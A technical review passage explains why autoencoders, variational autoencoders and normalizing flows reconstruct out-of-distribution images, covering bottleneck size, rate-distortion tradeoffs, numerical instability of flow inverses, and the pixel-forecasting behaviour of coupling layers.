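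Variety in the training data made the problem worse. A fully connected network trained on all 15 products had a smaller reconstruction error than networks trained on one product each, yet it was much worse at finding defects. In the separate networks, detection kept improving as the loss fell. You and colleagues suggest that copying is easier than learning many kinds of object at once. *Toward Multi-class Anomaly Detection* (2024) instead attributes copying to the model and its training method, because a plain autoencoder trained on toy data copied its input even with a single class. If variety does encourage copying, CIFAR-10 should encourage it more than Fashion-MNIST. That would fit the AUROCs of Yong and colleagues, where only the CIFAR-10 models reconstructed the unseen dataset better than their own.

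Cai, Chen and Cheng (2024), in *Rethinking Autoencoders for Medical Anomaly Detection from A Theoretical Perspective*, replied that a small code makes copying impossible. They consider a network with $D$ features just before the code, a code of $d$ numbers, and $D$ features again just after it, with linear layers in between. Copying requires weight matrices that satisfy

$$W^{(1)}W^{(2)} = I_{D\times D}$$

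This is a set of $D^2$ equations, and the two matrices contain $2Dd$ adjustable weights. Cai and colleagues argue that there is no solution when the equations outnumber the weights, which happens when $d < D/2$. Counting equations is a loose method, but comparing matrix ranks gives a stronger result. The product of the two matrices has rank at most $d$, while the identity matrix has rank $D$, so a linear bottleneck of $d$ numbers rules out exact copying whenever $d < D$.

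The result rules out only the ability to copy every possible set of features. To redraw a digit, a clothing model needs to copy only images made of edges and smooth patches, a small part of all possible images. Cai and colleagues observed that autoencoders with small codes reconstruct some abnormal areas, and attributed this to the networks' ability to generalise. Bouman and Heskes chose a two-number code partly to settle this point, and copying cannot explain what they found. The small autoencoders of Agarwala and colleagues turned random noise into strokes, which is also evidence against literal copying.

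A large code does not necessarily make an autoencoder copy its input. Cai and colleagues found that reconstruction errors on chest X-rays fell until the code reached 512 numbers, half the number of features, and then levelled off. Beyond that size, the error was still lowest on the training images, higher on new healthy images and highest on abnormal ones.

### How large a code is too large

Cai and colleagues also varied the code size on four medical datasets. They trained the networks only on healthy images, and the table gives the AUROC for detecting abnormal ones.

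| Code size | RSNA (chest X-ray) | VinDr-CXR (chest X-ray) | Brain Tumor (MRI) | BraTS2021 (MRI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.605 | 0.486 | 0.865 | 0.805 |
| 32 | 0.628 | 0.525 | 0.871 | 0.821 |
| 16 | 0.675 | 0.564 | 0.859 | 0.826 |
| 4 | 0.729 | 0.613 | 0.708 | 0.794 |
| 1 | 0.665 | 0.594 | 0.366 | 0.728 |

In every column the AUROC rises and then falls as the code shrinks. Cai and colleagues explain the peak with information theory, treating an abnormal image as a healthy image plus a lesion. The ideal code would carry exactly as much information as healthy images contain, so it could reconstruct the healthy part but not the lesion. A larger code can reconstruct lesions too, and a smaller one reconstructs even healthy images poorly. The best size was 16 or 32 numbers on the brain scans and 4 on the chest X-rays, so no single size suits all datasets.

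The number of values in a code is only a rough guide to the information it holds, because one number with enough decimal places can store several. For example, 0.3742 could encode the brightness values 37 and 42. *Quasi-Binarized Autoencoders* (Hanaoka, Nakao and colleagues, 2026) therefore describes a network that limits the information directly. The network restricts every code value to the range from 0 to 1 and adds random noise to it. The noise makes nearby values hard to tell apart, so each value can carry only a limited number of bits, whatever encoding the network learns. This limit applies to both healthy and abnormal images.

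This network has 32,768 code values for an image of 16,384 pixels. In tests on seven medical datasets, it detected anomalies when noise limited the code to about 6,200 bits per image, although by the usual rules a code twice the size of the image would be useless for this. The mean AUROC was 0.805 with that limit and 0.590 with practically no noise. On two datasets, the AUROC with so little noise was below 0.5, so the network reconstructed abnormal images at least as well as normal ones. Its skip connections also make copying unusually easy, because they carry fine detail from the encoder to the decoder.

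The training task mattered too. In another set of runs, Hanaoka and colleagues corrupted the input images with random blobs and trained the network to return the clean originals. Copying the input does not solve this task, and the mean AUROC without the bottleneck was still 0.797. So an autoencoder can learn to nearly copy its input when both its code and its training task allow it, and either one can prevent this.

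### Copying without a bottleneck

If nothing limits the code, the architecture largely determines whether a network copies unfamiliar images. In *Identity Crisis*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2019) compared a one-layer fully connected network, a ten-layer fully connected network and a 20-layer convolutional network. They trained each to output its own input, with layers wide enough to copy it perfectly. After training on 60,000 MNIST digits, all three handled new digits and blends of digits well, but only the convolutional network came close to copying other kinds of picture.

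They then trained networks on a single image of a 7. Many functions fit one example perfectly, including the identity function, which copies any input, and a constant function, which always returns the 7. Convolutional networks with up to five layers learned something close to the identity. Those with 20 layers returned the 7 for any input, and networks of intermediate depth behaved like edge detectors. Deep fully connected networks also tended towards the constant function.

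For a fully connected network with one layer, Zhang and colleagues proved what happens. Split a new image $x$ into a part $x_\parallel$ that is a multiple of the training image and a remainder $x_\perp$ perpendicular to it. The trained network returns

$$f(x) = x_\parallel + R\,x_\perp$$

where $R$ is the matrix of random weights from before training. One example corrects the weights along one direction only, and the rest of the image comes back scrambled. A convolutional layer applies the same small filter at every position, so a single image gives it many examples. A 5×5 filter on a grey image has 25 weights, and an image contains hundreds of 5×5 patches. Once 25 of these are linearly independent, they determine all the weights, and the layer copies every image.

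The shallow convolutional networks trained on a single 7 learned almost nothing about sevens, yet they could reproduce a shoe. This supports the view that the ability to reconstruct images comes from the architecture. Unlike those networks, a VAE trained on clothing must pass the image through a code of about 100 noisy numbers. Its filters can place edges and patches anywhere in the picture, but the code still has to specify where they go.

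### Shared features and blends

An autoencoder with a bottleneck can still compress unfamiliar images by using features they share with its training data. Havtorn and colleagues support this explanation for hierarchical VAEs by pointing to strong correlations between the low-level features of familiar and unfamiliar data. *Brain-like Variational Inference* (2024) supports it more directly by testing VAEs trained on MNIST on other sets of characters. Its own variant, the iP-VAE, had the lowest reconstruction error of the models compared and could even reconstruct natural images. The paper attributes this to primitive visual codes that are not specific to digits. But if shared strokes were enough, the other models should have done equally well, so how a model finds and combines the features must matter too.

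*Autoencoding Under Normalization Constraints* (Yoon, Noh and Park, 2021) calls the failure "outlier reconstruction" and shows that it can occur in an autoencoder that has not learned to copy. As Bouman and Heskes summarise the paper's example, the surface of images that the decoder can produce has to pass between separate clusters of training data, and the autoencoder reconstructs an outlier there intact. The blend of 0 and 1 is an example of this. Interpolation explains less well why a model trained on clothing can reconstruct digits, since a handwritten 7 does not obviously lie between a shirt and a shoe.

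The three explanations make different predictions about which images should come back:

- A network that copies should reproduce anything, including noise and images with shuffled pixels.
- A network that relies on shared features should reproduce digits and house numbers but fail on noise.
- A network that only interpolates should reproduce mixtures of its training images and fail on most other datasets.

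For autoencoders with a real bottleneck, shared features are the explanation that best fits the published results. This explanation is also consistent with failures such as that of Yong and colleagues' clothing VAE, because a small code may be unable to describe the positions of all the strokes in a digit.

### What the code cost changes

In a VAE, the code cost also limits how much information the code carries about the training images. Alemi, Poole and colleagues (2017), in *Fixing a Broken ELBO*, analyse the balance between this cost and reconstruction. They call the average code cost the rate, $R$, and the negative of the reconstruction term the distortion, $D$. Then

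$$\text{ELBO} = -(D + R), \qquad H - D \;\le\; I \;\le\; R$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the data and $I$ is the information that the codes carry about the images. The ELBO depends only on the sum of $D$ and $R$. A model that spends 80 nats on the code and none on distortion has the same ELBO as one that spends nothing on the code and has a distortion of 80, although one reconstructs every image perfectly and the other ignores its input.

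They demonstrated this by training one architecture with four different weights β on the KL term, using a version of MNIST in which every pixel is black or white. The decoder generates each pixel based on earlier ones, so it can draw a plausible digit even without a code. The losses in the table are in nats, and a lower total means a better ELBO.

| β | Rate | Distortion | Total | Reconstructions | Newly generated images |
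|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 156 | 4.8 | 161 | Nearly perfect | Very poor |
| 0.15 | 120.3 | 8.1 | 128 | Same digit, same style | Degraded |
| 1.0 | 6.2 | 74.1 | 80.3 | Same digit, details vary | Very good |
| 1.1 | 0.0004 | 80.6 | 80.6 | Unrelated to the input | Good |

The models with β at 1.0 and 1.1 have almost the same ELBO, but the model with β at 1.1 reconstructed an 8 as a 3. The model with the best reconstructions has the worst ELBO and generates the worst digits. Across 209 training runs with 12 architectures, Alemi and colleagues found that the models that reconstructed best fell furthest short of the theoretical optimum. They suspect that current priors are too simple to describe such detailed codes. A VAE can therefore reconstruct images well without modeling their density well, even when it was trained on those images.

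Unlike PCA's error, the ELBO includes a KL term that penalizes an unfamiliar image if its code is far from the training codes. If the encoder gives one code number a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 0.1, that number alone adds about 52 nats to the penalty. The decoder can still turn the code into an accurate picture, so the reconstruction error can be small even when the ELBO is poor. Similarly, the point (100, 100) has no error under PCA although it lies far from the data. The high likelihoods that Xiao and colleagues found suggest that many real datasets such as MNIST do not receive codes with such large penalties.

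Training keeps the KL penalty on the code low on average for clothing images, but this doesn't set a hard limit for unfamiliar ones. Given a digit, the encoder may place the code farther from zero or make it more precise than usual, and the decoder then receives more information than it typically gets for a garment. Hanaoka and colleagues instead add noise of a fixed size, so their limit applies to every image.

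A strict limit on the code pushes reconstructions towards typical examples. D'Alessandro, D'Amato and colleagues (2026) trained VAEs on coloured MNIST digits for *GENESIS*, a model of human memory, and capped the information in the code at values from 0 to 8 nats. Reconstructions were accurate at 8 nats and worsened steadily as the cap was lowered. At 0 nats, all examples of a digit converged on one prototype. The network could still produce the right prototype because it received the digit's identity and colour separately. A VAE trained on clothing without such labels, with a code that could hold very little information, would presumably return an average garment. By contrast, the VAEs that compress images for latent diffusion models are trained with only a very small penalty on information in the code, so that they keep fine detail.

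### Held-out kinds of image

Leaving out one kind of image and keeping everything else the same is a more controlled test than switching datasets. In *Can VAEs Generate Novel Examples?* (2018), Bozkurt, Esmaeili and colleagues trained VAEs with a 50-number code on MNIST without the nines, then gave them nines to reconstruct.

They started from a theorem about a decoder flexible enough to represent any function. For pixels scored as black or white, the best such decoder returns a weighted average of the training images $x_i$:

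$$\hat{x}(z) = \sum_i w_i(z)\,x_i, \qquad w_i(z) = \frac{q(z|x_i)}{\sum_j q(z|x_j)}$$

The weight of a training image depends on how likely the encoder is to give it the code $z$. If $z$ is nine times as likely to come from a certain 4 as from a certain 7, and practically never comes from anything else, the decoder returns a mixture of 90% the 4 and 10% the 7. A VAE of this kind could produce a 9 only if some mixture of other digits looked like one.

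A VAE with one hidden layer in its encoder and decoder nevertheless produced passable nines. One with three hidden layers produced images closer to the weighted average given by the theorem, which in most cases was a single training image. Across 17 architectures, the number of layers mattered more than the number of parameters. All the networks with one hidden layer matched the unseen digit, whatever their width.

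Counterintuitively, the theorem implies that a more powerful model can reconstruct fewer images. If a VAE trained on clothing fitted its training set as closely as possible, it would reconstruct a 7 as a garment or a mixture of garments. When a clothing-trained VAE returns a 7, its decoder has therefore not memorised the training images. It may have learned reusable parts, or it may be too simple to do anything but copy most images to its output.

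The weight on the KL penalty also affects how a VAE treats unseen images. *Rate-Regularization and Generalization in VAEs* (Bozkurt, Brooks and colleagues, 2019) used more than 6,000 VAEs to test whether a heavier weight prevents memorisation, as regularisation usually does. Most of the experiments used 163,840 computer-drawn images of a J-shaped Tetris piece that varied in position, size, rotation and colour. One test withheld certain combinations of these properties in a checkerboard pattern, so that the networks saw every colour and every size but not every pairing of the two.

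Lowering the weight usually improved the reconstruction of held-out images. When the training images were sparse, networks with three layers memorised at high weights, and some of their reconstructions resembled neighbouring training images, but this disappeared at low weights. Only small networks trained on sparse data did best at an intermediate weight. Tests on Fashion-MNIST, MNIST and two other datasets gave broadly similar results, although on one dataset of simple 3D shapes the larger network also did best at an intermediate weight.

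The similarity of the held-out images to the training images mattered more than the number of training images. The checkerboard test, with about 82,000 training images, was roughly as hard as a random split with 16,000, and the typical distance from a test image to its nearest training image was similar in both. By that standard, a handwritten digit is a severe test for a clothing model, since even the nearest garment looks quite different. All the networks in this study had codes of 10 numbers, so the study cannot show whether a larger code and a lower weight would have the same effect. Explaining why some clothing VAEs redraw digits and others return garments would require varying both settings in the same network.

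## Why a flow reconstructs every image, and when rounding errors prevent it

Whether a VAE reconstructs an unfamiliar image depends on its code size, its depth and the weight on the KL term. Decoding a flow's full code gives back the input, whatever the network's weights are.

### One coupling layer, three sets of weights

The table compares three networks that could supply the scale $s$ and the shift $t$ in the earlier coupling layer, $y_a = s x_a + t$, with $x_a = 5$ and $x_b = 4$. The first is initialized as in Glow, where Kingma and Dhariwal set the last convolution of each coupling network to zero so that every coupling layer starts by copying its input. The second has random weights, and the third stands for a trained network. The last column gives the log-density of the input in nats, with a standard Gaussian prior.

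| Network | $s$ | $t$ | Output | Decoded $x_a$ | Log-density |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of training | 1 | 0 | (5, 4) | (5 − 0)/1 = 5 | −22.3 |
| Random weights | 0.5 | 10 | (12.5, 4) | (12.5 − 10)/0.5 = 5 | −88.7 |
| Trained | 2 | −7 | (3, 4) | (3 + 7)/2 = 5 | −13.6 |

The weights change the code and the density, but the decoded value is always 5 because the inverse cancels whatever scale and shift the network produces. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (2020) describes flow layers in general as invertible by design for all weights, which makes the whole network invertible.

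An untrained Glow therefore only standardises the colour channels and mixes them by rotations. It would reconstruct a house number from SVHN as faithfully as a Glow trained on CIFAR-10 for weeks. So the Glow pictures that Choi and colleagues printed beside their VAE pictures cannot be evidence for any account of what Glow learned, and a lower error for Glow than for a VAE on SVHN would show only that Glow's code discards no information.

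### Where a flow's training does affect the picture

Researchers who restore damaged images value flows for this property. *Generative Flows as a General Purpose Solution for Inverse Problems* (2021) points out that a flow gives every image exactly one code, so reconstruction without error is easy. In *Invertible generative models for inverse problems*, Asim, Daniels and colleagues (2019) trained Glow on CelebA faces and compared it with generative adversarial networks (GANs), which produce images from a short code. A GAN trained on the same faces removed a man's glasses and beard because both are rare in CelebA, but Glow kept them.

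This property is also a drawback, as Asim and colleagues note, because the flow's range includes every unwanted image. When they searched for the code whose image best matched a noisy photograph, Glow reproduced the noise along with the face unless they penalised codes far from zero.

Training made a visible difference when the model had only partial information about an image. In one experiment, Asim and colleagues recorded 7,500 random weighted sums of an image's 49,152 pixel values and searched for an image that fitted them. Countless images fit, so the result depends on which ones the method tends to produce. On faces from CelebA, Glow gave sharper results than the Deep Decoder, a network that uses no training data. On faces from another collection, with features that are rare in CelebA, the two gave results of comparable quality. The advantage of training was therefore smaller on less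 familiar faces, and reconstructing the images from their full codes could not have revealed this.

### How repeated layers lose the input

The argument for perfect reconstruction assumes exact arithmetic. Neural networks usually compute with 32-bit numbers, which hold about seven significant digits. This is often precise enough to keep reconstruction errors very small. *FloDR* (2026), which uses a flow to draw two-dimensional maps of data, measured median relative errors of $3 \times 10^{-7}$ to $6 \times 10^{-7}$ after encoding and decoding. With 64-bit numbers, the error stayed below $10^{-14}$.

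Behrmann, Vicol and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding and Mitigating Exploding Inverses in Invertible Neural Networks*, showed that the error can also grow until the reconstruction fails. Their simplest example has two inputs, both equal to 1. Each layer leaves the first alone and replaces the second by

$$x_2 \;\to\; 0.1\,x_2 + 0.123456789$$

The inverse subtracts 0.123456789 and divides by 0.1. After $n$ layers, the exact value is

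$$0.13717421 + 0.86282579 \times 10^{-n}$$

Only the second term depends on the starting value. Near 0.137, neighbouring 32-bit numbers are about $1.5 \times 10^{-8}$ apart, so storing the final value can introduce an error of up to $7.5 \times 10^{-9}$. Each layer of the inverse multiplies that error by 10.

| Layers | Exact value | Part that depends on the input | Possible error after decoding |
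|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.223456789 | 0.086 | 0.000000075 |
| 4 | 0.137260493 | 0.000086 | 0.000075 |
| 7 | 0.137174296 | 0.000000086 | 0.075 |
| 8 | 0.137174219 | 0.0000000086 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.137174210 | 0.000000000086 | 75 |

By the eighth layer, the part that depends on the input is smaller than the gap between neighbouring 32-bit numbers. The computer can then store the same code for quite different inputs, so no decoder could tell them apart. After ten layers, an input of 1 might be reconstructed as anything between about −74 and 76. With 64-bit numbers, the input could be recovered until about the seventeenth layer.

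If the layers only added 0.123456789 without multiplying by 0.1, the inverse would only subtract, so rounding errors would add up instead of growing tenfold at each inverse layer. Applying ten layers and then inverting them would produce an error of a few millionths at most.

### Bounds for additive and affine layers

Behrmann and colleagues express this growth with Lipschitz constants. The Lipschitz constant of the inverse, $\mathrm{Lip}(F^{-1})$, is the largest factor by which decoding can stretch the distance between two codes. If encoding introduces a rounding error $\delta_1$ and decoding introduces $\delta_2$, the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ satisfies

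$$\|x - \hat{x}\| \;\le\; \mathrm{Lip}(F^{-1})\,\|\delta_1\| + \|\delta_2\|$$

With a constant of 10,000, an encoding error of one millionth can become an error of 0.01 in the image. For ten layers of the example above, the constant is $10^{10}$.

An additive coupling layer uses a shift but no scale, so $y_a = x_a + t(x_b)$. Its inverse differs only in the sign of the shift, and both directions have the same bound:

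$$\mathrm{Lip}(F) \le 1 + \mathrm{Lip}(t), \qquad \mathrm{Lip}(F^{-1}) \le 1 + \mathrm{Lip}(t)$$

This holds for every possible input. An affine coupling layer, the kind with a scale as well, has no such bound. One reason lies in how its output responds to a small change in $x_b$:

$$\frac{\partial y_a}{\partial x_b} = x_a\, s'(x_b) + t'(x_b)$$

If a small change in $x_b$ alters the scale by 0.0001, the output moves by 0.0005 when $x_a = 5$, but by 0.5 when $x_a = 5{,}000$. Since $x_a$ can be arbitrarily large, no single constant bounds this effect for all inputs. The inverse has the same problem, and it also divides by $s$, which greatly magnifies errors when $s$ is close to zero. Pixel values have a maximum, but later layers of a flow take their inputs from earlier layers, and an unfamiliar image may push those values far beyond their usual range.

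The bound for additive layers guarantees little in a deep network, because the layers' constants multiply. If $\mathrm{Lip}(t)$ were 1 in each of 96 layers, the bound would be $2^{96}$, or about $8 \times 10^{28}$. Behrmann and colleagues acknowledge that such bounds are loose and use them mainly to compare designs.

Their experiments support the comparison. When they trained invertible networks to classify CIFAR-10 images, the additive ones stayed invertible but the affine ones did not. Reconstruction error also depended on the other layers. In the additive network, it was 0.043 with 1×1 convolutions and 0.00011 with fixed shuffles of the channels.

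### Why training stabilises the inverse only near the training images

A flow's training objective discourages the kind of layer in the rounding example. The log-determinant in the likelihood is the sum of the logs of the Jacobian's singular values, which are the factors by which the flow stretches or shrinks space in different directions. A very small singular value lowers this sum. It also means that the flow shrinks space almost to nothing in one direction, and the inverse must stretch it back.

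Because the log-likelihood contains the logarithm of each singular value, very small singular values lower it sharply. Raising a singular value from 0.001 to 0.002 adds 0.69 nats, while raising one from 1 to 1.001 adds only 0.001. Each layer that multiplies by 0.1 lowers the log-likelihood by 2.3 nats, so training pushes such scales upwards. But the Gaussian prior penalises large codes, which discourages the flow from stretching space too much.

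The usual classification loss does not reward a stable inverse. In the classification experiments, one affine network ended with a smallest singular value of $1.9 \times 10^{-12}$ and an infinite reconstruction error. When Behrmann and colleagues added the flow objective to its loss with a weight of only 0.00001, the smallest singular value rose to 0.035, the error fell to 0.0013, and the accuracy stayed at about 89%.

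But the objective averages over training images, so it doesn't control the Jacobian elsewhere. To show this, Behrmann and colleagues trained large flows on points from a two-dimensional checkerboard between −4 and 4. An affine flow whose scales could take any value between 0 and 1 became non-invertible outside that square. Restricting the scales to between 0.5 and 1 reduced the instability but did not remove it. A Residual Flow had low errors everywhere.

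Residual Flows belong to a different design, in which each layer computes $y = x + g(x)$ and the network $g$ has a Lipschitz constant below 1. This gives the inverse a bound for all inputs:

$$\mathrm{Lip}(F^{-1}) \le \frac{1}{1 - \mathrm{Lip}(g)}$$

If $\mathrm{Lip}(g) = 0.8$, inverting one layer can magnify an error by a factor of at most 5. The inverse has no direct formula, so the computer starts with a guess $x$ and repeatedly replaces it with $y - g(x)$. Stopping too early leaves an error separate from rounding error.

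### A Glow trained on CIFAR-10

Behrmann and colleagues tested publicly available Glow and Residual Flow models, both trained on CIFAR-10, on 10,000 images from each unfamiliar dataset. Texture contains pictures of surfaces, Places contains scenes, and tinyImageNet contains small photographs of many kinds of object. They also made three kinds of random noise. In the table, "overflow" is the share of images whose reconstruction error was infinite, and Glow's mean error covers only the remaining images.

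| Dataset | Glow, overflow | Glow, mean error | Residual Flow, mean error |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0% | 0.000063 | 0.029 |
| SVHN | 0% | 0.000055 | 0.073 |
| Texture | 37.0% | 0.078 | 0.020 |
| Places | 24.9% | 0.099 | 0.029 |
| tinyImageNet | 38.9% | 0.16 | 0.035 |
| Uniform noise | 100% | none left | 0.017 |
| Gaussian noise | 100% | none left | 0.0072 |
| Two-valued noise | 100% | none left | 0.0019 |

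The Residual Flow did not overflow on any dataset. Its errors on CIFAR-10 and SVHN were much larger than Glow's, probably because its inverse ran for a limited number of steps. In a separate test on faces, its visible errors disappeared with more steps.

Glow, trained on CIFAR-10, never overflowed when inverting CIFAR-10 images, but it overflowed on a quarter or more of the images in three other photographic datasets. One could therefore use overflow to detect OOD images. Based only on the percentage of images that overflowed, the AUROC would be about 0.69 on Texture and tinyImageNet, 0.62 on Places and 1 on noise. Including the size of the finite errors might raise these figures.

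On SVHN, however, overflow would do no better than guessing at telling the images from CIFAR-10's, and Glow's mean error is slightly lower than on CIFAR-10. SVHN shows house numbers, so overflow should flag its images if it tested whether Glow had learned CIFAR-10's animals and vehicles. Overflow and error seem to depend more on fine detail and strong contrast, which noise has in abundance and blurred house numbers lack. Behrmann and colleagues did not test that explanation.

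The failures also depend on choices that have little to do with learning. Running the same weights with 64-bit numbers would reduce the rounding errors without changing the learned distribution. Restricting the scales improves stability with almost no effect on how well a flow fits its data. On CIFAR-10 test images, Behrmann and colleagues measured 3.51 bits per dimension for ordinary affine layers, 3.50 for restricted ones and 3.55 for additive ones. Only the ordinary affine flow became unstable when generating new images.

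A failed reconstruction does not prove that an image is unfamiliar, either. Behrmann and colleagues took flows trained on CelebA and searched for altered versions of training images that the flows would reconstruct badly. They kept the changes within the range of the random noise that training adds to each pixel, so every altered image was a valid sample from the training distribution. Both affine flows, one with ordinary scales and one with restricted scales, failed completely on images that looked identical to the originals.

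### Whether the likelihoods are still valid

Flows compute likelihoods with the change-of-variables formula, which requires an invertible function. Behrmann and colleagues conclude that likelihoods are not meaningful where a flow is numerically non-invertible, and that OOD detectors based on Glow's likelihoods may be unreliable. In the checkerboard experiment, the affine flow's density became undefined outside the training square.

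The density can still be accurate when the inverse fails, because computing an image's likelihood requires only the pass from image to code. In the rounding example with ten layers, the code for $x_2$ is 0.13717421 and the log-determinant is $10 \log 0.1 = -23.03$. With a Gaussian prior, the log-density of $x_2$ is about −23.95. Rounding the code changes the log-density by less than a millionth, but makes it impossible to recover the input.

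Xu and Campbell (2023), in *Embracing the chaos*, studied this contrast in flows with hundreds of layers by comparing ordinary 64-bit arithmetic with 2,048-bit arithmetic, which they treated as exact. On two synthetic distributions, the errors in the computed points grew exponentially and reached the scale of the data in fewer than 100 steps. Yet the relative errors in the log-density were only about 0.1% to 1%.

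Xu and Campbell explain this by the shadowing property of some dynamical systems, in which a computed path may drift far from the true path with the same starting point but stay close to the true path from a slightly different one. If the log-density changes smoothly, the computed value is then nearly right for a point very near the intended one. Xu and Campbell prove error bounds on this basis, but they tested mainly MixFlows, which average over many repetitions of one layer, and did not test Glow on images. Their result shows that a bad reconstruction doesn't imply a wrong likelihood, but leaves open whether Glow's likelihoods on Texture or noise are accurate.

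The dispute hardly matters for SVHN, because Glow inverts SVHN images as accurately as its own training images. An exploding inverse therefore cannot explain why flows trained on CIFAR-10 give these images of house numbers such high likelihoods. The explanation must lie in the density that the flow learned.

### Newer flows

Recent image flows often use transformers. One of these, TarFlow, splits an image into a sequence of pieces and computes the scale and shift for each piece from the pieces before it. The inverse recovers the first piece, uses it to recover the second, and continues through the sequence (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2025, *Accelerating Inference of Discrete Autoregressive Normalizing Flows by Selective Jacobi Decoding*). This inverse, like Glow's, is exact for any weights.

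One method decodes up to 4.7 times faster by guessing all the pieces at once in some layers and refining the guesses together. It is guaranteed to reach the exact answer in no more steps than the ordinary inverse, but it gains its speed by stopping earlier. Any remaining error then comes from stopping early as well as from rounding.

These models still have numerical problems. *Bridging Stochastic Flow Maps and Boltzmann Generators with Normalizing Flows* (2026) notes that TarFlow's exponential scale overflows when its argument reaches about 88, since $e^{89}$ exceeds the largest 32-bit floating-point number. A later design, StarFlow, limits the argument and replaces the exponential with a function that grows more slowly.

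Many modern flows also train on images with added Gaussian noise, partly to prevent numerical loss of invertibility. Ruscio, Hitge and colleagues (2026), in *Normalizing Flow Maps*, explain the price. The flow gives exact likelihoods for noisy images, and a separate denoising step produces the clean picture:

$$\hat{x}_0 = x_\sigma + \sigma^2 \nabla \log p_\sigma(x_\sigma)$$

Here $x_\sigma$ is the noisy image and $\sigma$ is the noise level. The change-of-variables formula does not apply to this step, so the likelihood of the clean image is unavailable. Ruscio and colleagues propose a family of invertible maps between noise levels that recovers this likelihood.

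Because the denoising step uses the gradient of the learned density, how well it cleans an unfamiliar image depends on training. Encoding and decoding alone would return a noisy house number unchanged, whatever the flow's weights.

Continuous-time flows move an image gradually along a learned velocity field. The exact motion is reversible, but a computer approximates it with finite steps. Suppose the velocity equals the current value $x$, and the computer moves from $x = 1$ for a time of 0.5 in a single step. It arrives at 1.5. Stepping back from there uses the velocity 1.5 instead of 1, so it ends at $1.5 - 0.5 \times 1.5 = 0.75$. With two steps each way, it ends at 0.88. *Free Lunch for Stabilizing Rectified Flow Inversion* (2026) found that errors from this simple method also accumulated most in a large image generator when the number of steps was small.

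*FALCON* (2025) trains a continuous flow to work in a few large steps and adds a loss term that encourages invertibility. Running the flow forwards and then back still left errors of about 0.01. A second network, trained on 200,000 generated pairs to run the flow in reverse, recovered the codes to within 0.0001, comparable to flows that are invertible by design. But the second network learned this accuracy from the first model's own output, so nothing guarantees it for unfamiliar inputs. If such a pair of networks reconstructed an unseen dataset faithfully, the result would show something about what they had learned, as it does for a VAE.

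## What a flow's layers learn from images

A flow reconstructs every image from its full code, so anything it has learned about images must show in the scales and shifts its layers compute. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a RealNVP on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs of objects, then gave it a face from CelebA and displayed the scales and shifts as pictures. In the first coupling layers, the shifts traced the face about as closely as they traced an ImageNet photograph.

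The codes also resembled the input images. When a RealNVP trained on images of clothing encoded a handwritten 7, the digit's edges were still visible in the code, and they stood out clearly when Kirichenko and colleagues averaged the codes over 40 draws of the noise added to the pixels. Each part of the code corresponded to a part of the image, which would be unexpected if the code were organised around the kind of object shown.

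### Why likelihood rewards forecasting

A coupling layer gives a network some of the pixel values and hides the rest. The network outputs a shift $t$ and a log-scale $s$ for each hidden value $x$, and the layer transforms $x$ into $y = (x + t)\,e^{s}$. Each $s$ is added to the log-determinant, so training pushes $s$ upwards. But a large $s$ also magnifies $x + t$, and the Gaussian prior penalises large codes. The layer can therefore use a large scale without a large penalty only where $-t$ is close to $x$, which means the network has predicted the hidden value well.

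If the output goes straight to the prior, the log-density of one hidden value is

$$\log p = s - \tfrac{1}{2}(x+t)^2 e^{2s} - \tfrac{1}{2}\log 2\pi$$

This is the log-density of a Gaussian forecast with mean $-t$ and standard deviation $e^{-s}$. Suppose the hidden value is 100.

| Forecast $-t$ | Scale $e^{s}$ | Output $y$ | Log-density (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 0.1 | 1 | −3.7 |
| 90 | 0.5 | 5 | −14.1 |
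| 98 | 0.1 | 0.2 | −3.2 |
| 98 | 0.5 | 1 | −2.1 |

The best scale for an error of size $r$ is $1/r$, and with it each halving of the error adds 0.69 nats, or one bit, to the log-likelihood. Improving the forecast from 90 to 98 adds about 2.3 bits. The same improvement on half the values of a CIFAR-10 image would add roughly 3,600 bits. The formula does not depend on the object in the picture, so an unfamiliar image gets a high likelihood whenever its hidden pixels are easy to forecast.

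Lu, Hao and Chen (2026), in *Deep Networks Favor Simple Data*, measured how much the scales matter in practice. They ranked the CIFAR-10 test images by Glow's likelihood, by the log-determinant and by the log-density of the code. The likelihood ranking had a Spearman correlation of 0.9975 with the log-determinant ranking and 0.588 with the log-density ranking, where 1 means identical rankings and values near 0 mean unrelated ones. In Glow, the 1×1 convolutions and the actnorm layers contribute the same amount to the log-determinant of every image, so differences in the log-determinant between images come from the scales in the coupling layers.

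### Forecasts from neighbouring pixels

Kirichenko and colleagues describe two ways a layer can predict hidden pixels equally well in familiar and unfamiliar images. The simpler way is to use the colours of neighbouring pixels. Under RealNVP's checkerboard mask, every hidden pixel away from the border has a visible pixel on each of its four sides, and neighbouring pixels usually have similar values.

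A RealNVP with only two coupling layers was trained on Fashion-MNIST and then given MNIST digits. Its networks easily predicted the hidden pixels in both datasets. The scales they output were especially large in the background and in big patches of one colour, where a pixel is easy to predict from its neighbours. For example, a pixel surrounded by black is almost certainly black too.

Masks that hide channels instead of pixels have the same effect. Before applying such a mask, the flow rearranges every 2×2 block of pixels into four channels, each a coarser copy of the picture. When the mask hides two of the four channels, every hidden pixel still has visible neighbours.

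### Layers that pass information on

The other mechanism appears when a pixel's neighbours are hidden. Kirichenko and colleagues replaced the checkerboard mask with a horizontal one, which hides either the top or the bottom half of the image, and trained a three-layer RealNVP on images of clothing. The first layer had to change the bottom half using only the top half. It predicted the bottom half poorly and left the image nearly unchanged. The second layer changed the top half using the bottom half, and its prediction was almost perfect, even for MNIST digits, which were not in the flow's training data.

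A network trained on clothing could not predict the top half of a digit from the bottom half alone. Kirichenko and colleagues explain that the first layer had encoded information about the top half in the bottom half, where the second layer could use it. The third layer likewise used information about the bottom half that the second had stored in the top. Kirichenko and colleagues call this coupling layer co-adaptation.

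For example, an image might have just two pixels, with a value of 52 at the top and 37 at the bottom. The first layer adds a hundredth of the top value to the bottom one, giving 37.52. The second layer then uses the decimals to predict the top value, 52, exactly. This works for any pair of two-digit values, so a network could learn it from images of clothing and apply it to images of digits. In a real flow, the noise added to each pixel would obscure such decimals, but the network could spread the information across the 392 pixels in each half.

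Co-adaptation is easy to see with the horizontal mask, but ordinary flows do not use that mask. Kirichenko and colleagues only hypothesise that co-adaptation also occurs with the standard masks, alongside prediction from neighbouring pixels.

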